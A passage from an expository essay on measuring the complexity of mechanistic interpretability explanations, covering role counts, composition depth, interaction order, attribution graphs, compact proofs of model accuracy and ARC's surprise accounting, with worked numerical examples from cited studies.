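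The baseline circuit leaves out the backup and negative heads and the three borderline ones. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, whereas the 26-head circuit's is 0.46 away. Five roles are therefore enough for faithfulness alone, and the need for the others becomes apparent only when one ablates more heads and compares the circuit with the model again. Even the 26-head circuit fails the hardest version of that test, in which a search found sets of heads, usually from several classes, whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart.

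A node with several jobs doesn't fit into a partition at all, because a partition gives each node only one cell. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by replacing the heads' output with output from altered prompts. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 for the correct position and −1 for an inverted one, and T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random one and −1 for an inverted one. With both signals correct, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. One could count the two signals as separate roles, but then the things being counted are no longer heads.

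Roles can also merge at a coarser resolution. Duplicate-token and induction heads both output the position of the first "John", but they compute it differently. They count as one role if only outputs and effects have to match, and as two if inputs must match too. The right resolution may depend on the prompt. Patel and colleagues suggest that, for the Dallas question, Texas could have its own group while the surrounding southern states share one.

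### Weighting roles by description length

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi object to counting entities in general, because it is often unclear what counts as one entity and because a very complex entity counts the same as a very simple one. A count of roles treats "attend to the previous token" and S-inhibition as one role each, although Wang and colleagues couldn't say exactly what form the S-inhibition signals take.

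A natural reply is to weight each role by the number of bits needed to describe it. For N nodes, the total is then about

Σ L(r) + N log₂ K_eff

where L(r) is the description length of role r, and the second term covers saying which role each node has. At 300 bits per role, the seven definitions take 2,100 bits and assigning the 26 heads takes another 69. Nearly all the length is in the definitions, so their content matters far more than how evenly the heads are spread.

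Weighting works only if each definition is detailed enough to reproduce what the role does. A short label for S-inhibition makes the role look simple because it leaves out the parts nobody understands. Without a better description, a receiver would need the weights of all four heads. At 8 bits per weight, these take about 6.3 million bits, thousands of times more than the rest of the explanation. The formula for the two signals is a much shorter substitute, but it predicts only the logit difference, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal value.

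The weighted total is a form of description length, so it also depends on the chosen code. It can help decide when to split a role, since a split is justified if it saves more bits than it adds. Bushnaq and colleagues' rule for grouping subcomponents works on the same principle. Splitting the backup heads into four roles adds three definitions and about 14 bits for the finer assignment, or 914 bits in all. The split would probably not save that much on ordinary prompts, where these heads contribute little. It could be worthwhile if the explanation also has to predict the model's behavior after the name movers are ablated.

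## Depth of composition and the number of interacting parts

A count of roles leaves out how the roles depend on one another. If seven roles all act directly on the input, a reader can take them one at a time in any order. If each role uses the result of the one before, the reader has to follow all seven in sequence. Depth of composition measures this difference. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in an explanation. A step that uses only the input has depth 1, and any other step s has

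depth(s) = 1 + max depth(r)

where r ranges over the steps whose results s uses. The explanation's depth is the largest value among its steps.

The names circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads but a depth of only four. Its longest chain runs from the previous-token heads through the induction and S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

Gao and colleagues describe string closing as a two-step mechanism and nesting depth as a three-step one, although the string-closing circuit has more edges.

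| | String closing | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the longest chain | 2 | 3 |
| Edges | 9 | 4 |
| Last layer in the circuit | 10 | 4 |

The last row shows why depth differs from the number of layers a circuit spans. The string circuit computes two signals in the first MLP layer and doesn't use them until layer 10, so a reader can skip the layers in between.

The step counts are less reliable than they appear because they start at different points in the two circuits. For nesting depth, Gao and colleagues count the token embedding as the first step, but for string closing they start with the MLP layer that reads the embeddings. Both circuits have three steps if the embedding is counted and two if it isn't. A safer conclusion is that the nesting depth circuit is at least as deep as the string closing circuit, with fewer than half as many edges.

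### Average path length and logical depth

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measure a related quantity in attribution graphs. These graphs cover a single prompt, and each edge estimates how much one active feature contributed to another or to the output. The researchers, at Anthropic, take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the entries of Aᵏ give the total strength of all paths with exactly k edges. Let p_k be the strength of such paths from the prompt's tokens to the output. The average path length is then

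Σ k p_k / Σ p_k

Suppose the output gets half its input directly from a token and half along a four-edge path through three features. The average path length, weighted by share of input, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. If the direct edge supplied 90 per cent of the input, the average would fall to 1.3, but the longest path would still have four edges. The average therefore suits a reader who only wants the main influences, but a reader who wants the whole mechanism is better served by the maximum.

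The average also omits some of the computation. Attribution graphs contain error nodes for activity that the features fail to reproduce, and a path that starts at an error node never reaches a token. Long paths pass through more features, so they lose more of their strength to errors. If every feature gets a tenth of its input from errors, a path through one feature keeps 90 per cent of its strength and a path through six keeps 53 per cent. Graphs with large errors therefore probably look shallower than the computation they represent.

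Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s, is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces an object. A random string and a string of a million 1s are both fairly shallow, because their shortest programs finish quickly. A trained neural network could have high logical depth, because its short training code may take weeks to run. Logical depth therefore captures some of the computation that description length ignores.

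Logical depth is a poor substitute for depth of composition. It measures the running time of the shortest program, not of the explanation someone has written, and running time includes steps that don't depend on one another. For example, a loop adds 1,024 numbers with 1,023 additions in sequence, but adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on gives a chain of only ten additions.

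### Shortening a path by changing the units

Depth depends on the choice of units, as edge counts do. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the output of MLP blocks using sparsely active features. A per-layer transcoder has separate features for each block. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

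For a prompt about capital cities, the average path length was 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder, each with 10 million features. Repetition can account for much of the difference. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1.

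That seems a fair simplification if the model is only amplifying one signal. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, and would be unfaithful if the original model also has it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a toy network whose algorithm is known. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

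(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, two for each XOR, and the second has one neuron that checks whether both XORs are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features detected the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. A circuit of depth two had become one of depth one.

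The training penalty encourages early features to write the results of later steps instead of leaving later features to compute them. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature grows with the length of a single vector that joins everything the feature writes to all layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to one layer has a vector of length 1, and a feature that writes with strength 1 to each of nine layers has a vector of length √9 = 3. Nine separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 9 and so a larger total penalty.

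The shortcut in the toy network also grows much faster than the circuit it replaces. With n pairs of inputs instead of two, the two-step circuit needs 2n + 1 neurons, while the lookup table needs 2ⁿ features for the true cases alone. For ten pairs, that is 21 neurons against 1,024 features. Evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. A short path in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model's own computation is shallow.

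### How many inputs a step combines

The lookup table is also harder to read because each of the four features that write the final answer depends on all four inputs at once. Each step in the original circuit combines only two values, first two inputs and then two XOR results. The interaction order of a step is the number of inputs a reader has to consider jointly to know what it does. Flattening the toy circuit halves its depth but doubles its interaction order from two to four.

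An additive step has an interaction order of 1, however many inputs it has, because the effect of each input is the same whatever the others are. For two inputs that are either 0 or 1, a simple test is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

which is zero if the step is additive. Compare a step that adds its inputs with one that uses the first as a gate for the second:

| x | y | Additive: 2x + 3y | Gated: 5xy |
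|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Test | | 0 | 5 |

Changing y from 0 to 1 always adds 3 in the additive step, but in the gated step it adds 5 or nothing, depending on x. The difference in description length between the two kinds of step grows quickly with the number of inputs. An additive step with ten binary inputs takes 11 numbers to describe (one per input and a constant), but a step in which all ten interact freely can take 1,024.

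Language models contain both additive and gated steps. The formula for the S-inhibition heads in the names circuit, 2.31 P + 0.99 T, is additive, so inverting the position signal P lowers the predicted logit difference by 4.62 whatever the name signal T is. The attention head in the string-closing circuit is gated, because the quote detector determines how much of the quote-type classifier's value reaches the final token. Its interaction order is 2 because the query is constant, and would be 3 if the query varied.

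The averaging step in the nesting-depth circuit is additive for a list of fixed length, since each open bracket adds the same amount. If the length varies, the effect of a bracket also depends on the number of tokens. Interaction order therefore depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover. It can also depend on the scale, because taking logarithms turns a product of positive numbers into a sum. Anyone who reports an interaction order should state which inputs and scale they used.

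### How many variables people can relate at once

Psychologists have a similar measure for mental tasks. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue that working memory limits are best described by the complexity of the relations a person can process in parallel. They define that complexity as the number of related dimensions, or sources of variation. For example, "larger than" relates two things, while a proportion such as 2/3 = 4/6 relates four.

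Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, looked for the upper limit on the number of variables people can process. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up data on an everyday topic, and participants chose the wording that matched it. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data. A two-way interaction might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. Each further variable changes how the others combine.

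Halford and his team kept the amount of information roughly equal, for instance by comparing one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars. This matters because a larger graph would be harder to read however many variables interacted. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Confidence fell too, according to the University of Queensland (2005). The team concluded that four related variables are about the most a person can process.

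The result links interaction order to difficulty experimentally, and edge counts lack such a link. But it comes from one task and 30 people, none of whom were reading circuits. Heath and Hayes (1998), commenting on the original theory, questioned its distinction between parallel and serial processing and how representative the theory's evidence was. The first objection matters for circuits because a limit on parallel processing applies only where the reader can't break a step into smaller ones.

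In its account of how psychologists analyse such tasks, *Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people stay under the limit. One is segmentation, which splits a task into simpler parts done one after another. In a circuit explanation, this lowers the interaction order by adding depth. With the two-step version of the toy network, a reader never has to relate more than two things at once, whereas the lookup table requires relating four.

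The other is conceptual chunking, which recodes several variables as one. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation between three variables, but a driver can read it as a single number on a dial. The dial does not show how velocity depends on distance or time. The label "list depth" in the nesting circuit is a chunk of this kind. It replaces the number of open brackets and the number of tokens with one quantity, which makes the threshold step easy to follow. But to predict that the model fails on long lists, a reader has to unpack the label and consider both numbers again.

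### What attribution graphs leave out

The depth and edges of an attribution graph do not show its interaction orders. Bushnaq and colleagues make this point about their own graphs, whose nodes are pieces of weight matrices. The graphs show how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that relates them, and nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore consider their explanations incomplete.

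A common way to estimate a node's influence is to multiply its activity by the gradient, the rate at which the result changes with that activity. Suppose one step multiplies inputs of 3 and 4. Each input gets an attribution of 3 × 4 = 12. Another step adds two inputs of 12, and each also gets an attribution of 12. The two steps have identical edges, but removing the first input reduces the product to 0 and the sum only to 12.

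Gradients can also badly underestimate the strength of an influence. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this happens for effects through an attention head whose softmax is saturated, meaning that nearly all its weight is already on one token. In the earlier example, a quote has a match score of 10 and the 99 other tokens have scores of 0. The gradient method attributes about 0.04 of the quote's attention weight to its score, but setting the score to 0 would lower the weight by 0.99, to 0.01. An edge that carries most of the mechanism could therefore fall below the threshold and be dropped from the graph.

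Ameisen and colleagues avoid nonlinear edges by holding the attention pattern fixed at its values on the prompt. Their graphs therefore show what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. In a standard induction mechanism, one head first marks "Sally" as the token that came after "Aunt", and a later head attends to "Sally" by matching on that mark. The graph omits both the marking and the matching.

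The same method would remove most of the nesting-depth explanation. In the circuit as drawn, list depth affects the output only through a query, which helps determine the attention pattern. If the pattern were fixed, neither list depth nor the step that counts the brackets would have an edge to the output. The quote detector in the string-closing circuit would disappear for the same reason.

Putting attention back into the graph raises its interaction order, because each attention score depends on pairs of features, one at the query token and one at the key token. With about a hundred active features at each token, there are about 10,000 pairs for every two tokens, and each attention head weights them differently.

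MLP blocks could be worse, since each neuron may respond to a combination of many inputs. But Bushnaq and colleagues argue that if a network uses the same block to recall where the Eiffel Tower is and to do arithmetic on months, interactions between the two would cause errors, so training should discourage them. To check, they estimated how much each pair of subcomponents interacts by multiplying how much the pair write to the same neurons by how often both are strongly active on the same token. They scaled the result so that each subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

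In the first layer, most pairs of subcomponents scored far below 1. Many of the high scores came from subcomponents the team had already grouped together, or from a few that interact with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which may mean the decomposition of that layer is faulty. The researchers call the measure crude, and it doesn't test whether an interaction changes the model's output. The results suggest that interactions at MLP neurons may be manageable, but the measure can't give the interaction order of any particular step.

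### Easy chains and hard sums

Depth can overstate or understate how hard a circuit is to understand. Adding two ten-digit binary numbers by hand takes a chain of ten steps, because each column depends on the carry from the column before. But every column follows the same rule, so someone who understands two columns understands all ten. The chain of seven Copenhagen features is even easier to understand if the features only pass on a signal.

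One could count only the distinct kinds of step along a chain, which would give the binary sum a depth of 1. This again requires deciding when two steps have the same role. It also treats applying a rule once the same as applying it ten times, even though an error in the first column can spread to all the others.

A shallow explanation can be very hard to follow. A sum of 300 unrelated terms has a depth of 1 and an interaction order of 1, the lowest possible values, but nobody can hold all of them in mind. Attribution graphs are often more like such a sum than a long chain. Even after pruning, they can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and stronger pruning discards part of the explanation. On one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27, which lowered their completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. That score measures how much of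 the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

Two-digit addition in language models is a good example of a wide computation. The school method takes three steps: add the ones, carry, and add the tens. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku instead used several heuristics in parallel. Some features responded to a 6 and a 9 in the ones place and promoted answers ending in 5, while others promoted answers in roughly the right range. In a smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent across two-digit addition problems. Each heuristic is simple and the paths are short, but predicting the model's mistakes requires working out how all these contributions combine.

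## Proof length and what an explanation leaves unexplained

The surest way to find all of a model's mistakes is to run it on every possible input. A good explanation should make some of that work unnecessary, so we can also measure an explanation by how much work it saves.

In a simplified version of the nesting-depth circuit, the model's choice between `]` and `]]` depends only on the share of tokens that are open brackets. A list of 20 tokens has about a million (2²⁰) possible arrangements of open brackets, but their share can take only 21 values. Someone who knows that only the share matters can check 21 cases instead of a million. The real network also contains parts that the explanation omits, so a rigorous argument has to show that they can't change the answer, or count the cases where they might.

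An argument like this is called a compact proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to put lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. Each proof has two parts. The first is a written argument that a program, given the weights of any model with the right architecture, never returns a number above that model's true accuracy. The second is the trace, a complete record of running the program on one model. The trace is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues approximate a proof's length by the number of floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and so on) in the trace.

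The program must use the worst case for anything the argument doesn't establish. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to whatever values would reduce accuracy most.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, no MLP block and 8,320 weights. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

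A number's match score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, almost regardless of which number comes last and supplies the query. After the softmax, each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. Given 50, 49, 20 and 10, the head puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49. It then copies the numbers it attends to into the output scores, so 50 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

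The team turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. The main ones differ in how much of the explanation they use:

| Proof | Operations | Bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with low-rank attention scores | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |

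The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy and uses no understanding of the model.

The **cubic** proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. Gross and colleagues prove that the model gets the sequence 12, 31, 50, 7 right, for example, if it gets all the simpler versions right, such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7. They therefore only need to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ such combinations, about 262,000, and the proof takes the worst case over their order. It uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

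The sub-cubic proof is shorter still because it avoids going through every combination of three numbers. The model pays hardly any attention to a number well below the largest, so it barely matters which number it is. The proof replaces it with the worst case among all numbers at least a chosen distance below the largest, and counts the model as wrong whenever another number comes closer than that. It also assumes the worst about the small contribution that the last number makes directly to the output. The proof then only has to check pairs of numbers. It takes a sixteenth as many operations, but the guarantee falls to 70.2 per cent.

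Even that guarantee depends on an averaging trick. Suppose one contribution to the output is 0 when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, while a second is within 1 of 10 when it is even and within 1 of 0 when it is odd. Their sum is always at least 9. A proof that takes the worst case of each separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, but those two cases can't occur together because one requires an even number and the other an odd one. The trick moves the second contribution's average for each kind of number into the first, which makes the first 10 in both cases. The proof then subtracts only the remaining variation of 1, which gives 9 again. Without the trick, the model's guarantee is half as high for about the same number of operations, so understanding a model can improve the bound without shortening the proof.

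### Counting what remains unexplained

The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters still needed to determine the model's behaviour if we accept the proof's structural assumptions. To compute it, Gross and colleagues separate the parts of the computation that the proof describes from the black boxes whose values it has to look up, then add up the free parameters of all the black boxes. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 inputs and returns two numbers has 128 free parameters.

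For brute force, the whole model is one black box. It has 64⁴ possible inputs and returns 64 output scores for each, so the count is

64⁴ × 64 = 64⁵ = 2³⁰

or about a billion. That is far more than the model's 8,320 weights, because the proof doesn't use the fact that a small transformer produced the scores.

The cubic proof needs only five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries each and record how much each last number attends to each other number, what each number adds to the output when the head attends to it, and what the last number adds directly. The other two have 64 × 4 entries each and cover the effects of position. The total is 12,800 entries, which matches the reported 2¹⁴ when rounded to the nearest power of two.

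The cubic proof's count of unexplained dimensions stays almost the same, at about 2¹⁴, when the input grows from four numbers to 20. The proof still runs in under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4 per cent accuracy. The brute-force proof for 20 numbers would have 2¹²⁶ unexplained dimensions and take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. This stability in the cubic proof's count seems right for a measure of explanations, since a reader would have the same mechanism to learn in both cases.

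Shorter proofs usually leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but not always. The matrix of attention scores is very close to rank one, with a largest singular value about 620 times the second largest. The low-rank proof in the table therefore replaces the matrix's 4,096 entries with two lists of 64 numbers and a bound on the remaining error. Compared with the ordinary sub-cubic proof, it has half as many unexplained dimensions but takes about twice as many operations, probably because checking the decomposition adds operations and the matrix is too small for the approximation to save many. The figures are rounded to powers of two, so the true difference in operations could be much smaller.

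The counts are also high for such a simple mechanism. The sub-cubic proof leaves about 8,200 free parameters, nearly as many as the model has weights. Much of that count comes from the copying step, whose behaviour Gross and colleagues couldn't bound without multiplying out the matrices. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the model copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

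### Small errors that add up

Parts of the network that have little effect can also make a proof long or its bound weak. Computing the table of attention scores means multiplying the embedding, query and key matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this multiplication by approximating each matrix separately with a rank-one matrix. The actual error in the resulting table was small, but the worst-case bound on that error was orders of magnitude larger, so the guarantee on accuracy became trivial.

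To see why, suppose that the leftover part of each matrix is 32 × 32 and its entries all have the same size but random signs. Each entry in the product of two such matrices is a sum of 32 terms. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one term. A proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for a sum 32 times the size of one term. The gap between the typical and the worst case therefore grows by a factor of about 5.7 with each multiplication, reaching about 181 after three. One could account for the signs by multiplying out the matrices, but the proof was meant to avoid that work.

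Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, a proof may be long only because it is hard to prove the rest of the network irrelevant, and not because the mechanism is complicated.

### Modular addition

The transformers in that study had no MLP blocks, which are harder to compress because of their nonlinear functions. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 20 + 50 gives 11. Its attention is fixed, with equal weight on both numbers. Earlier work had found that such models use what researchers call the pizza algorithm:

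1. The model turns each number into a point on a circle. For a frequency k, which is a whole-number multiple of 2π/59, a becomes (cos ka, sin ka) and b becomes (cos kb, sin kb).
2. Attention averages the two points. If m is half the sum of the angles ka and kb, and d is half their difference, the average is cos d × (cos m, sin m).
3. The MLP doubles the angle m, which gives |cos d| × (cos 2m, sin 2m).
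4. Since 2m is k(a+b), each possible answer c can get the score |cos d| × cos(k(a+b−c)), which is highest when c equals a + b modulo 59.

The model adds up these scores over a few frequencies, which helps it tell the right answer from its neighbours.

Earlier researchers had confirmed the third step only by running the MLP on all 59² = 3,481 inputs. Yip and colleagues worked out how it happens. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency, with a shift φ in the angle. Each neuron's output weights follow a cosine with almost exactly twice that shift. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread shifts, their sum would be the integral

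∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

taken from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs, apart from the factor that depends on a − b. The MLP approximates this integral in the same way that one can estimate the area under a curve with rectangles, and each neuron supplies one rectangle.

This explanation makes a much shorter check possible. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the error within each rectangle is at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples the curve. This bound is the same for every a, b and c, so a single pass over the neurons covers all the inputs. Ignoring constant factors, brute force takes about 228 million operations for this MLP (3,481 inputs times 65,536 weights), while a check that is linear in the number of weights plus the number of inputs takes about 69,000.

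The bounds are loose, however. Across the model's four main frequencies, the proof's upper bounds on the relative error of the integral approximation range from 48 to 70 per cent, while the actual error is 3 to 5 per cent. Any bound below 100 per cent means the explanation has captured something, but these bounds cover the MLP's approximation error, not the model's accuracy. The team also trained 150 more models. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. The approximation was close for 82 per cent of the frequencies in those 100 models, and the median bound for those frequencies was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive method.

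Yip and colleagues also found that the pizza algorithm doesn't fully explain the model. The algorithm's scores are very small when cos d is close to zero, but the model still gets those sums right. A formula without the cos d factor fits the model's outputs better (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). They traced the difference to a second, weaker component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer exactly when the main component is weak.

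The later study *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealized networks built from cosine or square waves do modular addition perfectly as their width approaches infinity. Applying these proofs to a particular trained network would still require bounding its distance from the idealized one.

### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to choose between rival explanations. Its networks take two reorderings of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 possible reorderings, so there are 14,400 pairs of inputs. One earlier team had explained such networks in terms of matrices that represent the reorderings, and another in terms of cosets, which are sets of related reorderings that a neuron treats alike.

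Wu and colleagues found more structure than either. In a typical circuit, five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space stand for the five objects, and each reordering moves the points onto one another. The circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. If x and y are the inputs and z is a candidate answer, the sum of the neurons' outputs depends only on

x⁻¹ z y⁻¹

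where x⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes x. For the right answer, this combination leaves every object in place, whatever x and y are.

The proof uses that symmetry. It first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Since all pairs of inputs are equivalent for this network, running it once is enough to find the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the others. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. Whenever the margin is larger than the difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

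Across 100 trained networks, this check took 0.75 seconds on average, and brute force took 2.20. In theory, the speedup grows in proportion to the number of reorderings, which is 120 here, so constant factors evidently cancel most of it at this size. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but its guarantee was 0 per cent for about half.

On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The mean guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7 per cent. The failed proofs were informative because the team used them to find networks it had not understood.

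A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy for every network. The explanation could still be true, and Wu and colleagues think it identifies a real property of the neurons. But it leaves too much open, such as what the neurons output when they are active, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been needlessly harsh. A vacuous bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a good bound is strong evidence for one. They found roughly the reverse for causal interventions. The interventions that had supported the coset explanation also seemed to support it when they were repeated on a network it can't fit.

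### Proofs without handwritten arguments

In all these studies, someone had to write a new argument for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a more general method that starts from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a learned dictionary like a sparse autoencoder, but it describes many layers at once with a single set of features. The proof works through the network layer by layer, comparing the real activity with the crosscoder's version of it. If ε is the largest possible error in one layer, the error in the next is at most

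K ε + new error

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to 59. With current crosscoders, the bounds for a whole model are still vacuous, though those for a single MLP layer are not.

Part of the new error arises because the proof handles features separately, although several can affect the same neuron in the network. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with a penalty on such interactions. They then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. The penalty made the features easier to analyse one at a time, which should help readers as well as proofs.

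Other recent work makes the task easier by limiting the inputs that the guarantee covers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that an attention mechanism found on a single input persists for all inputs within a bounded neighbourhood. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* also restricts the inputs, but checks more detailed properties of the circuit, such as whether each edge is necessary and whether irrelevant changes to the input leave the output unchanged.

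### Length, tightness and reading

A proof's length means little unless we also know how tight its bound is. The shortest proof shows only that a model's accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which is true of every model and explains nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, using computational efficiency as a proxy for simplicity. But improving one score can worsen the other. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic proof, but its guaranteed accuracy is 25 percentage points lower, and the method does not determine which proof is better. Two proofs can be clearly ranked only if they have similar lengths or similar bounds.

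Across all the strategies Gross and colleagues tried, the proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds, which seems to count against the whole idea. They attribute this to compression, because shorter proofs rely on more approximations. But among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter the closer a model's attention scores were to rank one, as the explanation claims they are. In the clearest case, this accounted for 41 per cent of the variation between models.

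The number of operations is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is to read, because it measures only how much computation the explanation saves. A person would read the written argument rather than a trace of two million operations. The measure leaves that argument out, and the argument gets longer as the trace gets shorter. The brute-force argument fits in one sentence, whereas the sub-cubic one needs the point about mixtures of numbers, the rule about distances and the averaging trick. However, the same argument works for every model with that architecture, so a reader has to learn it only once for all 151.

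The result also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The averaging trick doubled the guarantee without changing the network or the basic explanation, and someone may find a better trick. Published proof lengths are therefore upper limits on the length needed to prove a given bound.

A lower bound on accuracy also doesn't measure how well an explanation predicts a model's mistakes. The nesting-depth explanation correctly predicts that the model will fail on long lists, but a proof built on it couldn't guarantee high accuracy on those lists. Gross and colleagues' method can be used with other scores, and they expect upper bounds to be straightforward to prove. An upper bound close to the lower one would show that the explanation accounts for the model's failures as well as its successes.

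### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' study, concluded that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact, and that it is generally very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although this is widely believed.

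ARC's alternative is to assume that there is no structure until someone points it out. For example, the best guess for the share of zeros in the digits of π is one tenth, because the digits look random. ARC calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation. For the leftover matrices with random signs, a heuristic explanation would use the typical error instead of one 181 times larger. It lacks the certainty of a proof, since the estimate may have to change if someone finds new structure. ARC also had a heuristic explanation made for the models that pick the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and it comes much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs do.

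To score such explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, which are features of the network that must be exactly as they are for the explanation to work. The second measures how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who accepts the explanation. These terms correspond to proof length and tightness, but both are in bits, so they can be added. The sum resembles a two-part code, except that the aim is to explain a given network rather than find the simplest network that behaves the same way.

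ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves of seven AND or OR gates each, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final OR gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

- **No explanation.** Each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.
- **The last gate is an OR gate.** An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing that the gate is OR and not AND takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.
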